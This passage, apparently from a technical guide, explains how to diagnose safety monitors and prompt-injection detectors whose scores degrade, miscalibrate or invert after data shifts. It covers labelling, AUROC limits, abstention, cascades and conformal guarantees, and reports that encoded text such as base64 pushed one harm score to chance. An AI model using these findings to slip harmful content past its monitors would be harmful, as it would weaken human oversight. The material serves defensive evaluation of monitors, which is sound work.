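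Labelling errors also matter more when harm is rare. Suppose labellers wrongly mark 1 percent of benign transcripts as harmful. In the running example of 10,000 transcripts, about 99 benign ones are then labelled harmful along with the 100 that really are, so about half of the transcripts labelled harmful are benign. The intact monitor's measured AUROC drops from 0.92 to 0.71, and the inverted monitor's rises from 0.24 to 0.37. Having a second person read every transcript marked harmful removes most of these errors and takes little work, since there are few such transcripts.

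The second reader shouldn't see the scores or the first label. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test collection for prompt-injection detectors, used this method to check 200 benign prompts. The two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 99.5 percent of cases, but on whether it was related to security in only 75.5 percent. The second question is vaguer, and relying on it would have produced much noisier labels.

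### Ruling out a broken pipeline

The quickest check is to run the old labelled examples through the live system again. If the software now reads the probability of "safe" instead of "unsafe", the AUROC on these examples will drop from 0.92 to 0.08 too. A shift in the traffic won't change this result. Updating the language model underneath a probe can change it, so the operator should also check model versions. This test won't detect swapped labels in the new sample, but reading twenty or so of the labelled transcripts by hand should expose them.

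Missing scores are harder to notice. Leong asked reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer, to rate the danger of a prompt from 0 to 1 and reply with only the number. With a limit of 16 tokens, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores for 100 prompts because the reasoning used up the limit. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores, and all three had an AUROC of 1.000.

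Leong's software had turned empty replies into a score of 1, so 12 of 31 models in an initial screen seemed to rate every input as extremely dangerous. Leong at first suspected that their training was the cause. When every case gets the same default score, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a monitor that has lost all its information.

A token limit that cuts off only some replies can produce any result, depending on the default score given to the missing ones. In Leong's tests, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens to answer half of the benign prompts and 117 to answer half of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts also had extra text appended, so harm itself may not explain the difference. At 80 tokens, o3 answered nearly all the benign prompts but only 13 percent of the harmful ones. If software gave the other 87 percent a default score of 0, they would rank below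 every benign prompt with a score above 0, and the AUROC could be as low as 0.13. With a default of 1, the AUROC would be close to 1. The operator should count the missing scores in each class before computing anything else.

Software defaults can also distort error rates. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a publicly released monitoring prompt, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The model refused to answer 174 times on the AgentDojo runs, and the software counted each refusal as a flag. Excluding the refusals lowered the false positive rate from 3.8 to 2.8 percent.

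Scores can also end up attached to the wrong cases. Luo and colleagues' software resumed from saved results after checking only that the file had the expected length. The list of prompts had changed, and 320 scores were affected. They confirmed the fault using the fact that a frozen detector must give identical prompts identical scores. After the repair, one confidence interval that had included 0.5 no longer did, and another that had excluded 0.5 now included it. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar fault in an earlier version of their study, which had paired some tool calls with the output of other calls. The repair changed 413 of 2,686 traces. Random mismatches like these pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they are easy to mistake for a degraded monitor.

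### Sampling the whole range of scores

A labelled sample drawn only from flagged transcripts, which reviewers already read, would miss most of the evidence for an inversion. An inverted monitor flags almost no harmful transcripts, so most of that evidence is in low-scoring transcripts that nobody has read.

Suppose instead that the operator sorts the 10,000 transcripts by score and labels 200 from the lowest 5 percent, 200 from the middle 90 percent and 200 from the highest 5 percent. The table shows how many harmful transcripts to expect in each group.

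| Monitor | Lowest 5% | Middle 90% | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact or miscalibrated | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Degraded | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inverted | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Comparing how common harm is at the two ends of the score range tests the monitor's direction and needs few labels. If harm were equally common at both ends, a split of ten harmful cases at one end and none at the other would occur in only about one in 500 samples.

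This sample overrepresents extreme scores, so an estimate of the AUROC for all traffic has to correct for that. Each labelled transcript gets a weight w equal to the size of its band divided by the number labelled there, which is 2.5 at the ends and 45 in the middle. The AUROC is then the weighted share of pairs in the right order:

AUROC = Σ wᵢwⱼc(i, j) / Σ wᵢwⱼ.

Here i runs over the harmful cases and j over the benign ones, and c is 1 if the harmful case scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie and 0 otherwise. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) derives weighted estimates of this kind for a classifier's AUROC and error rates in a population that differs from the sample.

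Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common approximation, (Σw)² / Σw², gives the number of equally weighted cases that would be equally informative. The inverted monitor's sample contains about 12 harmful transcripts, but they are only as informative as about three equally weighted ones, because the one or two from the middle have most of the total weight. A random sample of 600 would contain only six harmful transcripts, but they would have equal weights, so all six would count fully. Labelling transcripts from the ends is therefore the way to look for an inversion, but estimating AUROC precisely requires many more labels from the middle.

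### How many labels are enough

With n_h harmful and n_b benign cases, drawn independently and without ties, the AUROC of a monitor with no information varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((n_h + n_b + 1) / (12 × n_h × n_b)).

The table applies this to samples with 200 benign labels. The last column gives the number of randomly chosen transcripts that would contain that many harmful ones on average, if 1 percent of transcripts are harmful.

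| Harmful labels | Standard error at chance | AUROCs compatible with chance | Random labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.131 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 500 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.41 to 0.59 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.43 to 0.57 | 10,000 |

With 20 harmful labels, a measured AUROC of 0.24 is 3.8 standard errors below 0.5, which is strong evidence of an inversion. With only five, it is about 2 standard errors below, which is borderline, and the normal approximation is doubtful with so few cases. Adding benign labels barely helps, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the standard error for 20 harmful cases from 0.068 to 0.065.

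The number of harmful cases in a random sample also varies. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least 20, the operator would need about 2,600 labels instead of 2,000.

These standard errors are for testing whether the monitor is at chance. A confidence interval around the measured AUROC needs a different standard error. For an AUROC of 0.24 with 20 harmful and 200 benign labels, it is 0.056 if the scores in each class are normally distributed, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.13 to 0.35. Most evaluators use a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labelled examples with replacement and recomputes the AUROC.

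All of this assumes that the cases are independent, and transcripts from the same user often aren't. If two users wrote all 20 harmful transcripts, the sample is closer to two cases than to 20. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* gives no significance test for its AUROC of 0.137 because a single market event produced several overlapping rows of data. It only notes that the AUROCs for the other four test periods ranged from 0.483 to 0.868. Luo and colleagues had 23 results based on one pool of 200 goals, and estimated that these were worth about 2.5 independent results. The usual remedy is to redraw whole groups in the bootstrap, as Abbasi and colleagues did with 117 groups of related tasks. An operator would redraw users or conversations.

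### Finding harmful cases faster

A second model can reduce the amount of labelling needed. Suppose it picks out 200 of the 10,000 transcripts, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. The operator labels all 200 and a random 500 of the remaining 9,800, which should yield about 62 harmful cases. Because the two groups are sampled at different rates, their cases need different weights, and the 62 give about as much information as 12 equally weighted cases. A random sample of 700 would contain about seven.

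The random part of the sample is needed even though it contains only about two harmful cases. Without it, the sample would include only harmful cases that the second model detects. If both models rely on the same shortcut, the sample would miss the harmful cases where that shortcut fails, and the monitor would look better than it is.

Another option is to add harmful examples from a public dataset, but then the two classes may differ in ways unrelated to harm. Luo and colleagues tested their score on prompts written in simple encodings such as base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts but 0.50 to 0.52 when they encoded both classes, so the score had been detecting the encoding. A formula that uses no model and measures only how varied the characters are reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 when only the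 harmful prompts were encoded.

The choice of benign examples also affects the measured false positive rate. Shire and Kim collected benign prompts on security topics from public sources and wrote others to be difficult. At a fixed threshold, their detector based on the language model DeBERTa wrongly flagged 31 percent of the collected prompts and 48 percent of the written ones. A simpler detector based on word counts wrongly flagged 46 percent of the collected prompts and 33 percent of the written ones. Test cases written to be difficult therefore aren't reliably harder than real ones, so an operator can't correct for the difference by assuming they are.

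Precision is especially sensitive to which benign runs the sample includes. Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, but if 2 percent of runs were attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be correct. That figure would be 11.7 percent if all the benign runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent if all of them were designed to look suspicious.

### Ranking, then probabilities, then the threshold

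The operator should check AUROC first because it shows whether adjusting the monitor's scores could help. The operator should compare its confidence interval with both 0.5 and the monitor's AUROC from before the data changed.

The next measurement is the recalibration slope. The operator fits a logistic regression of the labels on the log-odds that the monitor stated:

log-odds of harm = a + b × (stated log-odds).

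A calibrated monitor has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A slope between 0 and 1 means the monitor's stated log-odds overstate the differences between cases. In the running example, the monitor whose scores all fell by 1.5 has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 3, so adding 3 to every stated log-odds recalibrates it. The degraded monitor has a slope of 0 and the inverted one a slope of −0.5.

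Extra harmful cases in the sample change the intercept by a known amount but do not change the slope, as long as the operator chose them without regard to the score. The expected calibration error, however, changes with the share of harmful cases.

The last step is to measure recall and the false positive rate at the current threshold. Recall is hard to measure precisely. If the monitor flags 13 of 20 harmful cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall runs from 43 to 82 percent. The false positive rate is easier to estimate, because when 1 percent of traffic is harmful, the false positive rate is within one percentage point of the flagged share of all traffic. That is accurate enough to check a target of 5 percent but not a target of 1 percent.

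### One score on several kinds of data

Luo and colleagues measured all of these quantities for one score. They trained it on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and kept 774 safe and 2,671 harmful prompts for testing. They then tested it on WildJailbreak, a public dataset that includes disguised requests, and on translated and encoded versions of the held-out prompts. They applied each translation or encoding to both the safe and the harmful prompts.

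| Test data | AUROC | Calibration error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.54 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.51 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.43 |
| French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.42 |
| Base64 | 0.507 | 0.708 | 0.02 |
| Rot13 | 0.498 | 0.684 | −0.01 |
| Caesar cipher | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 0.228 | 0.479 | −0.81 |

On WildJailbreak the score is mainly miscalibrated. It ranks samples somewhat less well than before, but its AUROC of 0.850 is still far above chance, while its calibration error is eight times the original. The calibration slope has hardly changed, from 0.54 to 0.51, so the score's values were already too spread out before the shift. Comparing 0.51 only with the ideal slope of 1 would wrongly attribute this problem to the new data. Part of the calibration error comes from the mix of classes, since giving both classes equal weight lowers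 it from 0.366 to 0.149.

Luo and colleagues set a threshold on 500 safe prompts to flag 1 percent of benign cases. On WildJailbreak, it flagged only 0.2 percent of benign cases and caught 3 percent of the harmful prompts. A threshold reset for the new data would have caught 25 percent of the harmful prompts.

On encoded text the score is degraded. All three AUROCs are close to 0.5 and all three slopes are close to 0. The calibration errors are the largest in the table, but recalibration can't repair them because the ranking is gone. The two languages in the rows above are in between, with a partial loss of ranking and a fairly large calibration error.

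Both the AUROC and the slope show that the score is inverted on Japanese. The translation program had made the prompts more alike, so this result is weak evidence about how the score would behave on prompts written by Japanese speakers, but it matters for an operator whose traffic goes through that program.

Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of tools from their detectors, as if every tool were new, and found that both ranking and threshold failed. For a detector that reads the sequence of calls, AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and the false positive rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 percent. Training had never included an unknown tool, so the detector had learned nothing useful about that input.

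### What incomplete reports can't settle

Many published evaluations give only error rates at one threshold. Those rates do put limits on the AUROC. If a monitor flags a share r of harmful cases and a share f of benign ones, any pair with a flagged harmful case and an unflagged benign one is in the right order, and any pair with the opposite flags is in the wrong order. The remaining pairs could go either way, so

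r(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − r).

The upper limit falls below 0.5 only if the monitor flags more than half of the benign cases, so error rates alone can't prove an inversion at any sensible threshold.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from benign ones, then tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench. Both sets contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them equals recall. The accuracy of one probe, trained on activations from Gemma-3-27b, fell from 99.4 percent on familiar data to 0.0 percent on HarmBench and 1.2 percent on AdvBench. On Dolly, a benign set, the same probe was 89.8 percent accurate, so its false positive rate was 10.2 percent.

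With a recall of 0, the AUROC of HarmBench against Dolly could be anything from 0 to 0.898. If the Dolly scores follow a standard normal curve, the threshold is 1.27, and recall is almost 0 in every row below.

| Mean harmful score | Standard deviation | Recall | AUROC | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.2% | 0.86 | Misplaced threshold |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.2% | 0.50 | Degraded |
| −1.5 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.14 | Inverted |

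The top row requires scores bunched very tightly under the threshold. This is less natural than what the other two rows require, though Tehabsim and colleagues found such bunching in a real detector.

Dolly is also a poor comparison because its general instructions don't resemble HarmBench's requests. Wang and colleagues had made a better comparison set for another experiment. They replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless words but kept the form, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63 to 92 percent of the harmless versions, which is good evidence that they relied heavily on form. If Wang and colleagues had also used the harmless versions to test the probes that failed on HarmBench, the AUROC between the harmful and harmless versions would have shown which failure had occurred.

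A single summary score can also hide two opposite errors. In PIDS-Bench, a detector based on the language model DistilBERT had an average F1 of 0.889 over prompts about medicine, law, finance and code. The table gives its results in two of these fields and the limits they place on AUROC.

| Field | Recall | False positive rate | Possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 0.42 to 0.98 |
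| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 0.74 to 1.00 |

The detector missed more than half of the attacks in code and blocked a quarter of the harmless prompts about law. In law, its ranking can't be inverted or near chance, so it is at least fair, and a higher threshold might help. In code, the rates fit either a sound ranking with too high a threshold or a ranking at chance. The false positive rate in law varied a lot between training runs, so the limits on ranking quality there are approximate.

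Even when a report gives an AUROC, its label may hide an inversion. Abbasi and colleagues call a result "near chance" if its interval includes 0.5 or its value is below 0.60. They point out that an interval entirely below 0.5 also qualifies, so an AUROC of 0.14 would get the same label as one of 0.50. All five intervals in their main comparison included 0.5, so the label hid no inversions there, but a reader who saw only the label couldn't know that. When they trained the same types of detector directly on AgentDojo, the AUROCs were 0.741 to 0.996, so the runs did contain usable information about attacks.

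### When one AUROC misleads

Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal curve, and harmful scores are split evenly between two normal curves centred at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Compared with the benign cases, the harmful cases centred at 2 have an AUROC of 0.92, and those centred at −2 have an AUROC of 0.08. The AUROC for the whole sample is exactly 0.50, and the recalibration slope is 0.

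The monitor looks degraded, but its score still contains a lot of information. At a prevalence of 1 percent, the chance of harm is 0.14 percent at a score of 0 and about 22 percent at a score of 3 or −3. Ranking cases by their distance from 0 would give an AUROC of 0.86. Labelling by bands reveals this pattern. Labelling 200 cases from each band would find about 13 harmful cases in the bottom band, one in the middle and 13 in the top band, whereas a fully degraded monitor would give two in each.

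The two halves may correspond to recognisable groups, such as chats and code, in which case the monitor works on one and is inverted on the other. A monitor can also be inverted within each group and still have a good overall AUROC. Suppose its AUROC is 0.24 within chats and 0.24 within code, but it scores everything that contains code 4 points higher. If 90% of harmful cases involve code and 90% of benign ones are chats, most comparisons are between harmful code and benign chats, and the overall AUROC is 0.84.

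*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) explains that such comparisons between groups make AUROC depend on the mix of groups. If half of the benign traffic in this example came to involve code, the overall AUROC would fall from 0.84 to 0.56 even if nothing changed within either group. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) addresses this by computing a second AUROC using only pairs of programs that attempt the same problem. The gap between this value and the overall AUROC comes from ranking problems instead of programs.

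An operator can do the same for each language, product or topic, but each group needs its own 20 or so harmful labels. Testing many groups also produces false discoveries. If a monitor performs at chance in twelve independent groups, the probability that at least one interval will lie entirely below 0.5 is about one in four.

AUROC can also look acceptable when the monitor is useless at its actual threshold. If benign scores are still standard normal and harmful scores are normal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the AUROC is 0.67. But a threshold that flags 1 percent of benign cases is at 2.33, more than three and a half standard deviations above the harmful mean, so recall is about 0.01 percent. Flagging 1 percent of transcripts at random would catch about 1 percent of the harmful ones. The chance of harm peaks at a score of 0.67 and then declines, so the ranking is reversed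 around the threshold.

Mohammad and colleagues prove that AUROC doesn't determine how many cases lie close to a threshold, even when the ranking is nearly perfect.

### Reading the results together

The operator reads the table from the top and stops at the first row that fits. "Old" values were measured on labelled data from before the shift.

| Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The old labelled examples no longer give the old AUROC, or many scores are missing | Broken pipeline or changed model; fix this and start again |
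| The AUROC interval includes both 0.5 and the old value | Undecided; label more harmful cases |
| Groups rank in opposite directions, or harm is most common at both ends of the score range | Mixed; diagnose each group separately |
| The AUROC interval is entirely below 0.5 and the slope is negative | Inverted |
| AUROC is above 0.5, but recall at the current threshold is reliably below the false positive rate | Inverted in the top part of the range |
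| The AUROC interval includes 0.5 but not the old value, the slope is near 0, and harm is about equally common in every band | Degraded to about chance |
| The AUROC interval lies between 0.5 and the old value | Partly degraded; the probabilities and threshold are probably wrong too |
| The AUROC interval includes the old value, but the slope, intercept or error rates have changed | Miscalibrated |
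| The AUROC interval includes the old value, and the slope, intercept and error rates match the old ones | No failure found |

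## Letting the monitor abstain when it is unsure

Diagnosing a monitor takes labelled harmful cases, which are slow to collect, and new traffic keeps arriving in the meantime. One precaution is to let the monitor decide only the clear cases and pass the rest to a person or a better model. This is selective prediction. It needs a confidence function, which gives every decision a number, and a cut-off below which the monitor abstains. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, use a common confidence function for classifiers with two labels. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label it picks, then

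confidence = ½ × ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 when p is 50 percent and grows as p approaches 100 percent.

Raising the cut-off lowers the acceptance rate, the share of cases that the monitor decides itself. The operator expects a lower error rate among those cases. This works only if the monitor's confident decisions are right more often than its less confident ones, and that can stop being true when the data changes.

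### One rule, four monitors

Suppose half of all cases are harmful, and scores average +1 for harmful cases and −1 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The monitor calls a case harmful if its score is above 0, so the confidence defined above is the distance between the score and 0. If the monitor decides every case, it is right on 84 percent of them. If it abstains on scores between −1 and 1, it decides 52 percent of cases and is right on 96 percent of those. Abstaining on scores between −2 and 2 raises accuracy to 99 percent, but the monitor then decides only 16 percent of cases.

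The table applies the cut-off of 1 to each failure. In the degraded monitor, scores for harmful inputs have fallen to the benign average. In the miscalibrated one, every score has fallen by 1.5.

| Monitor | Mean benign score | Mean harmful score | Accuracy on all cases | Acceptance rate | Accuracy on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −1 | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Degraded | −1 | −1 | 50% | 52% | 50% |
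| Miscalibrated | −2.5 | −0.5 | 65% | 65% | 76% |
| Inverted | 1 | −1 | 16% | 52% | 4% |

Abstaining when unsure makes the inverted monitor less accurate, because its most confident decisions are most often wrong. It doesn't help the degraded monitor, because every score is equally likely to come from either class, so selecting cases by score can't raise accuracy above 50 percent. A monitor that has lost only part of its ability to rank cases still gains a little. When the two classes have average scores of ±0.25, accuracy rises from 60 to 68 percent.

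The acceptance rate is 52 percent for the intact, degraded and inverted monitors, so it can't be used to detect degradation or inversion. The whole distribution of confidence is also the same for all three, because scores centred on −1 lie as far from 0 as scores centred on 1.

Most of the miscalibrated monitor's apparent improvement comes from benign cases, whose scores have moved further from the threshold. Its accuracy on the harmful cases it decides itself falls from 31 percent without abstention to 18 percent with it. The monitor also sends the wrong cases to review. A score of 0, in the middle of the review band, now means a 95 percent chance of harm, and harmful cases in the band outnumber benign ones by nine to one. The monitor clears the doubtful cases, which score around −1.5 and are as likely to be harmful as not, without review. Moving the threshold and the band down by 1.5 solves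 the problem completely.

### When confidence points the wrong way

Jones and colleagues prove a general version of the ±1 example. They define a decision's margin as its confidence if the decision is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. If the margins follow a normal distribution, or any of a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the cut-off steadily increases accuracy that starts above 50 percent and steadily decreases accuracy that starts below it.

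They also observed a fall in accuracy in practice. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they trained a classifier to recognise hair colour, which correlates with gender in that dataset. As they raised the cut-off, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in the worst-performing group fell from a starting point already below 50 percent. An operator who looked only at the average would have thought abstention was working. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next-worst, so abstention helped both groups but widened the gap between them.

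Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that, for any distribution, raising the confidence cut-off never lowers accuracy among accepted cases if and only if no band of confidence has a higher accuracy than all the cases above it taken together. Doku recommends checking this condition on held-out data before deployment. The check takes little work, but if the held-out data comes from before a shift, it can't rule out a reversal afterwards. In one of Doku's tests, on film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past ratings broke the condition three times, as often as abstaining at random did.

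*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports the same kind of problem in selective classifiers, which became confidently wrong on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Its tests on familiar data also show that temperature scaling, a standard way of recalibrating probabilities, improves calibration but doesn't noticeably improve a classifier's choice of which cases to accept.

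### High confidence after the ranking has gone

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated a monitor that stays fairly confident after it stops being accurate. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, froze it, and then perturbed the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but mean confidence, measured as the probability of the predicted label, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72 percent of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so abstaining below 0.8 would not have prevented any of those errors.

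Confidence stays high because noise in the embeddings becomes noise in the score, which can push a score across the threshold but doesn't pull scores towards it. In the ±1 example, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 makes the score less informative about harm and cuts accuracy from 84 to 62 percent. Yet the monitor abstains less often, with the acceptance rate at a cut-off of 1 rising from 52 to 76 percent, because the scores are more spread out.

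The main simulation adds noise ε to each embedding z and rescales the result to length 1:

new z = (z + ε) / ‖z + ε‖.

Each coordinate of ε is an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ, so the noise adds up over the embedding's 896 coordinates. At σ = 0.02, where the collapse occurs, the noise has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. Noise of that length turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a change of 2 percent in the embedding, or a turn of about 1 degree, which makes the collapse sound more surprising than it is.

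They also tried adding one fixed vector of length σ to every embedding, which turns each embedding by only about 1 degree at σ = 0.02. They report that the ranking again fell to around chance at the largest σ they tried. This is hard to explain, because adding the same vector to every embedding moves all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and should barely change their order.

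A real update applies one new function to all texts, so similar texts tend to move together instead of each receiving fresh random noise. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not match real updates, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown. Measurements on real models show much smaller losses. In the 18 comparisons by Shire and Kim, AUROC moved by less than 0.006. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes on two open models and then compressed or fine-tuned the models. Compression, which stores a model's weights with less precision, changed the median AUROC by at most 0.006. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.04 to 0.06, and 14 percent of the fine-tuned cases ended below 0.70. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still contained the information the probes needed. *Linear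 Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that probes could transfer even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated.

A collapse to chance is therefore a poor forecast of what an ordinary update will do. The simulation is better evidence that an operator can't use average confidence to check whether a monitor still works.

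### A second judge for the middle scores

Kramár and colleagues apply selective prediction to detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their Gemini cascade relies on the probe when its score is very high or very low, and sends the cases in between, about 8 percent, to a language model. They chose the two thresholds on validation data by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

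With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second judge, a cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error rose again when the cascade passed on more cases than the best setting did, so Flash wasn't the better judge of every case. Given the wide error bars, the cost saving is more certain than the accuracy gain. The test data deliberately differed from the validation data, so the cascade held up under at least some shifts.

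The cascade's success depends on its probe, however. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3 percent of harmful requests placed in very long prompts, but an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88 percent of them after training on short prompts. A cascade built on that attention probe would recover only the misses whose scores fell between the two thresholds.

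An inverted probe makes this limitation much worse. In the ±1 example, a band from −0.165 to 0.165 contains 8 percent of cases. Suppose that the second judge is perfect:

| Probe | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with a perfect second judge | Share of the probe's errors that the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 84% | 88% | 23% |
| Inverted | 16% | 20% | 5% |

The other 95 percent of the inverted probe's errors lie outside the band, so the cascade never sends them to the judge. Widening the band captures these errors only gradually, because those furthest from the threshold enter it last.

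### Checking a random share at every score

The simplest remedy is to send the second judge a random sample of cases from every score level, including those that the probe clears or flags with high confidence. If the judge already sees 8 percent of traffic, sampling 2 percent of all traffic adds about a quarter to its work. In the running example, where each batch of 10,000 transcripts contains 100 harmful ones, the sample includes only about two harmful cases per batch. After ten batches, the operator has about 20, which is enough to recognise an AUROC of 0.24 as an inversion.

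Randomly checking accepted cases can detect the failure but repairs very little of it. In the ±1 example, checking 2 percent of them raises the inverted cascade's accuracy from 20 to 22 percent. After finding the inversion, the operator still has to stop using the probe's confident decisions.

The judge can also make errors, so a person should recheck every transcript it marks as harmful, as with any labels for rare harm. Harmful cases that the judge misses are harder to find. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which cheap decision models and language-model judges tended to err on the same items. A person should therefore also check a few of the transcripts that both classifiers call benign.

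### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

The monitor can also abstain, however confident it is, when an out-of-distribution detector flags a case as unlike the training data. This can work well when the monitor is inverted only on an obviously new kind of traffic, such as a new language, because the detector may send nearly all of that traffic to the second judge. The drawback is that the second judge then has to decide most cases from the new product or language.

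Distance from the training data is a poor guide to error in general, though. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared ways of predicting which of an image classifier's answers were wrong. The classifier's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, and distance had 0.82. Combining distance with two confidence measures gave 0.88, which was worse than leaving distance out. The test images were all of a familiar kind, so this is weak evidence about shifted data, where one might expect distance to be more useful.

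Saeed and colleagues did test shifts, moving small language models that choose among listed options to tasks such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. A risk score based only on distance ranked errors at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50 for the two models. Their explanation is that distance predicts errors under some shifts but not others, because some unfamiliar tasks are easy and some knowledge questions that look familiar still get confident wrong answers. A monitor can have the same problem if it relies on a shortcut whose relation to harm has reversed, because the new inputs may look just like the old ones.

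### Cut-offs with a guarantee

Some recent methods choose the cut-off so as to guarantee a maximum error rate among accepted cases. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple one:

1. Choose a maximum error rate α, an accepted chance δ that the guarantee fails, and a list of K candidate cut-offs.
2. For each cut-off, count how many labelled calibration cases it accepts and how many of those decisions are wrong.
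3. Compute an upper confidence limit on each cut-off's true error rate, at level 1 − δ/K.
4. Among the cut-offs whose limit is at most α, use the one that accepts the most cases. If there are none, report that the target is unattainable.

Dividing by K corrects for trying several cut-offs. The theorem requires this division, but the printed pseudocode leaves it out, so anyone implementing the method should follow the theorem. With 20 cut-offs and α and δ both at 5 percent, a cut-off has to accept at least 117 calibration cases without error, or more if it makes any errors.

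The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same distribution. If the labels date from before an inversion, the guarantee is badly wrong. In the ±1 example, a cut-off with a 5 percent error rate before the averages swap has a 95 percent error rate afterwards. With labels from the new traffic, the method fails safely. The inverted monitor is wrong on at least 84 percent of accepted cases at every cut-off, so no cut-off passes and all cases go to review.

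Saeed and colleagues certified cut-offs on familiar tasks and two practice shifts, then measured the error on nine other shifts with three random seeds each, for 27 tests per model. With a learned score that combined several measures of uncertainty, the error exceeded the 10 percent target in 5 tests for the smaller model and 3 for the larger one. With the model's highest stated probability, it did so in 15 and 5. The learned score is clearly better for the smaller model, but Saeed and colleagues point out that neither score has a guarantee under shifts absent from calibration. On two of the new tasks, the smaller model was wrong on 30 to 60 percent of even the 5 percent of decisions it was most confident about, so no cut-off could have accepted many cases safely.

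One of their scores happened to rank errors backwards, with AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.20. Neither model got a certified cut-off with this score at the 10 percent target, which is the safe outcome. At a 20 percent target, the larger model did, and its error then exceeded the target in 9 of the 27 tests. That model was right on 91 percent of familiar cases, so even a backwards score could pass by accepting nearly everything.

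Some theoretical guarantees hold under shift without new labels, but they require other assumptions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes work in which abstention makes guarantees possible even when the inputs change arbitrarily, provided that the correct label for any given input stays the same. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also makes this assumption, known as covariate shift, and assumes a limit on how many times more common any kind of input can become, so that it can reweight old labelled cases. Reweighting can fail when a shortcut's relation to harm has changed.

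Even when the assumptions hold, the method may certify very little. In 1,024 simulated settings, *Certify or Refuse* issued 583 certificates with exact weights but only 8 with estimated ones. None of those certificates was wrong. It certified nothing when the data changed from questions about encyclopaedia articles to questions about news. It also requires a minimum acceptance rate, because a system could otherwise meet an error target by abstaining on almost every case.

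A safety monitor can meet such a target without catching any harmful cases. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful, a monitor that confidently clears every transcript never abstains and is wrong only 1 percent of the time, so it passes a 5 percent target. The operator should instead limit the share of harmful cases that the monitor clears without review. To show with 95 percent confidence that this share is below 5 percent, for a single cut-off fixed in advance, the operator needs at least 59 harmful cases from the new traffic, with no misses. At a 1 percent rate of harm, the operator would have to label about 5,900 randomly sampled transcripts to find that many.

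## Conformal guarantees under each failure

A selective classifier limits errors among the cases it decides itself. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee across all cases by having the monitor output a prediction set for each transcript, which may contain "benign", "harmful", both or neither. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, and the operator chooses the minimum coverage in advance. A set with both labels amounts to abstaining, and the operator can send that transcript to a second judge.

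### Split conformal prediction

The method goes back to work by Vladimir Vovk and others in the 1990s. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained classifier:

1. Set aside n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
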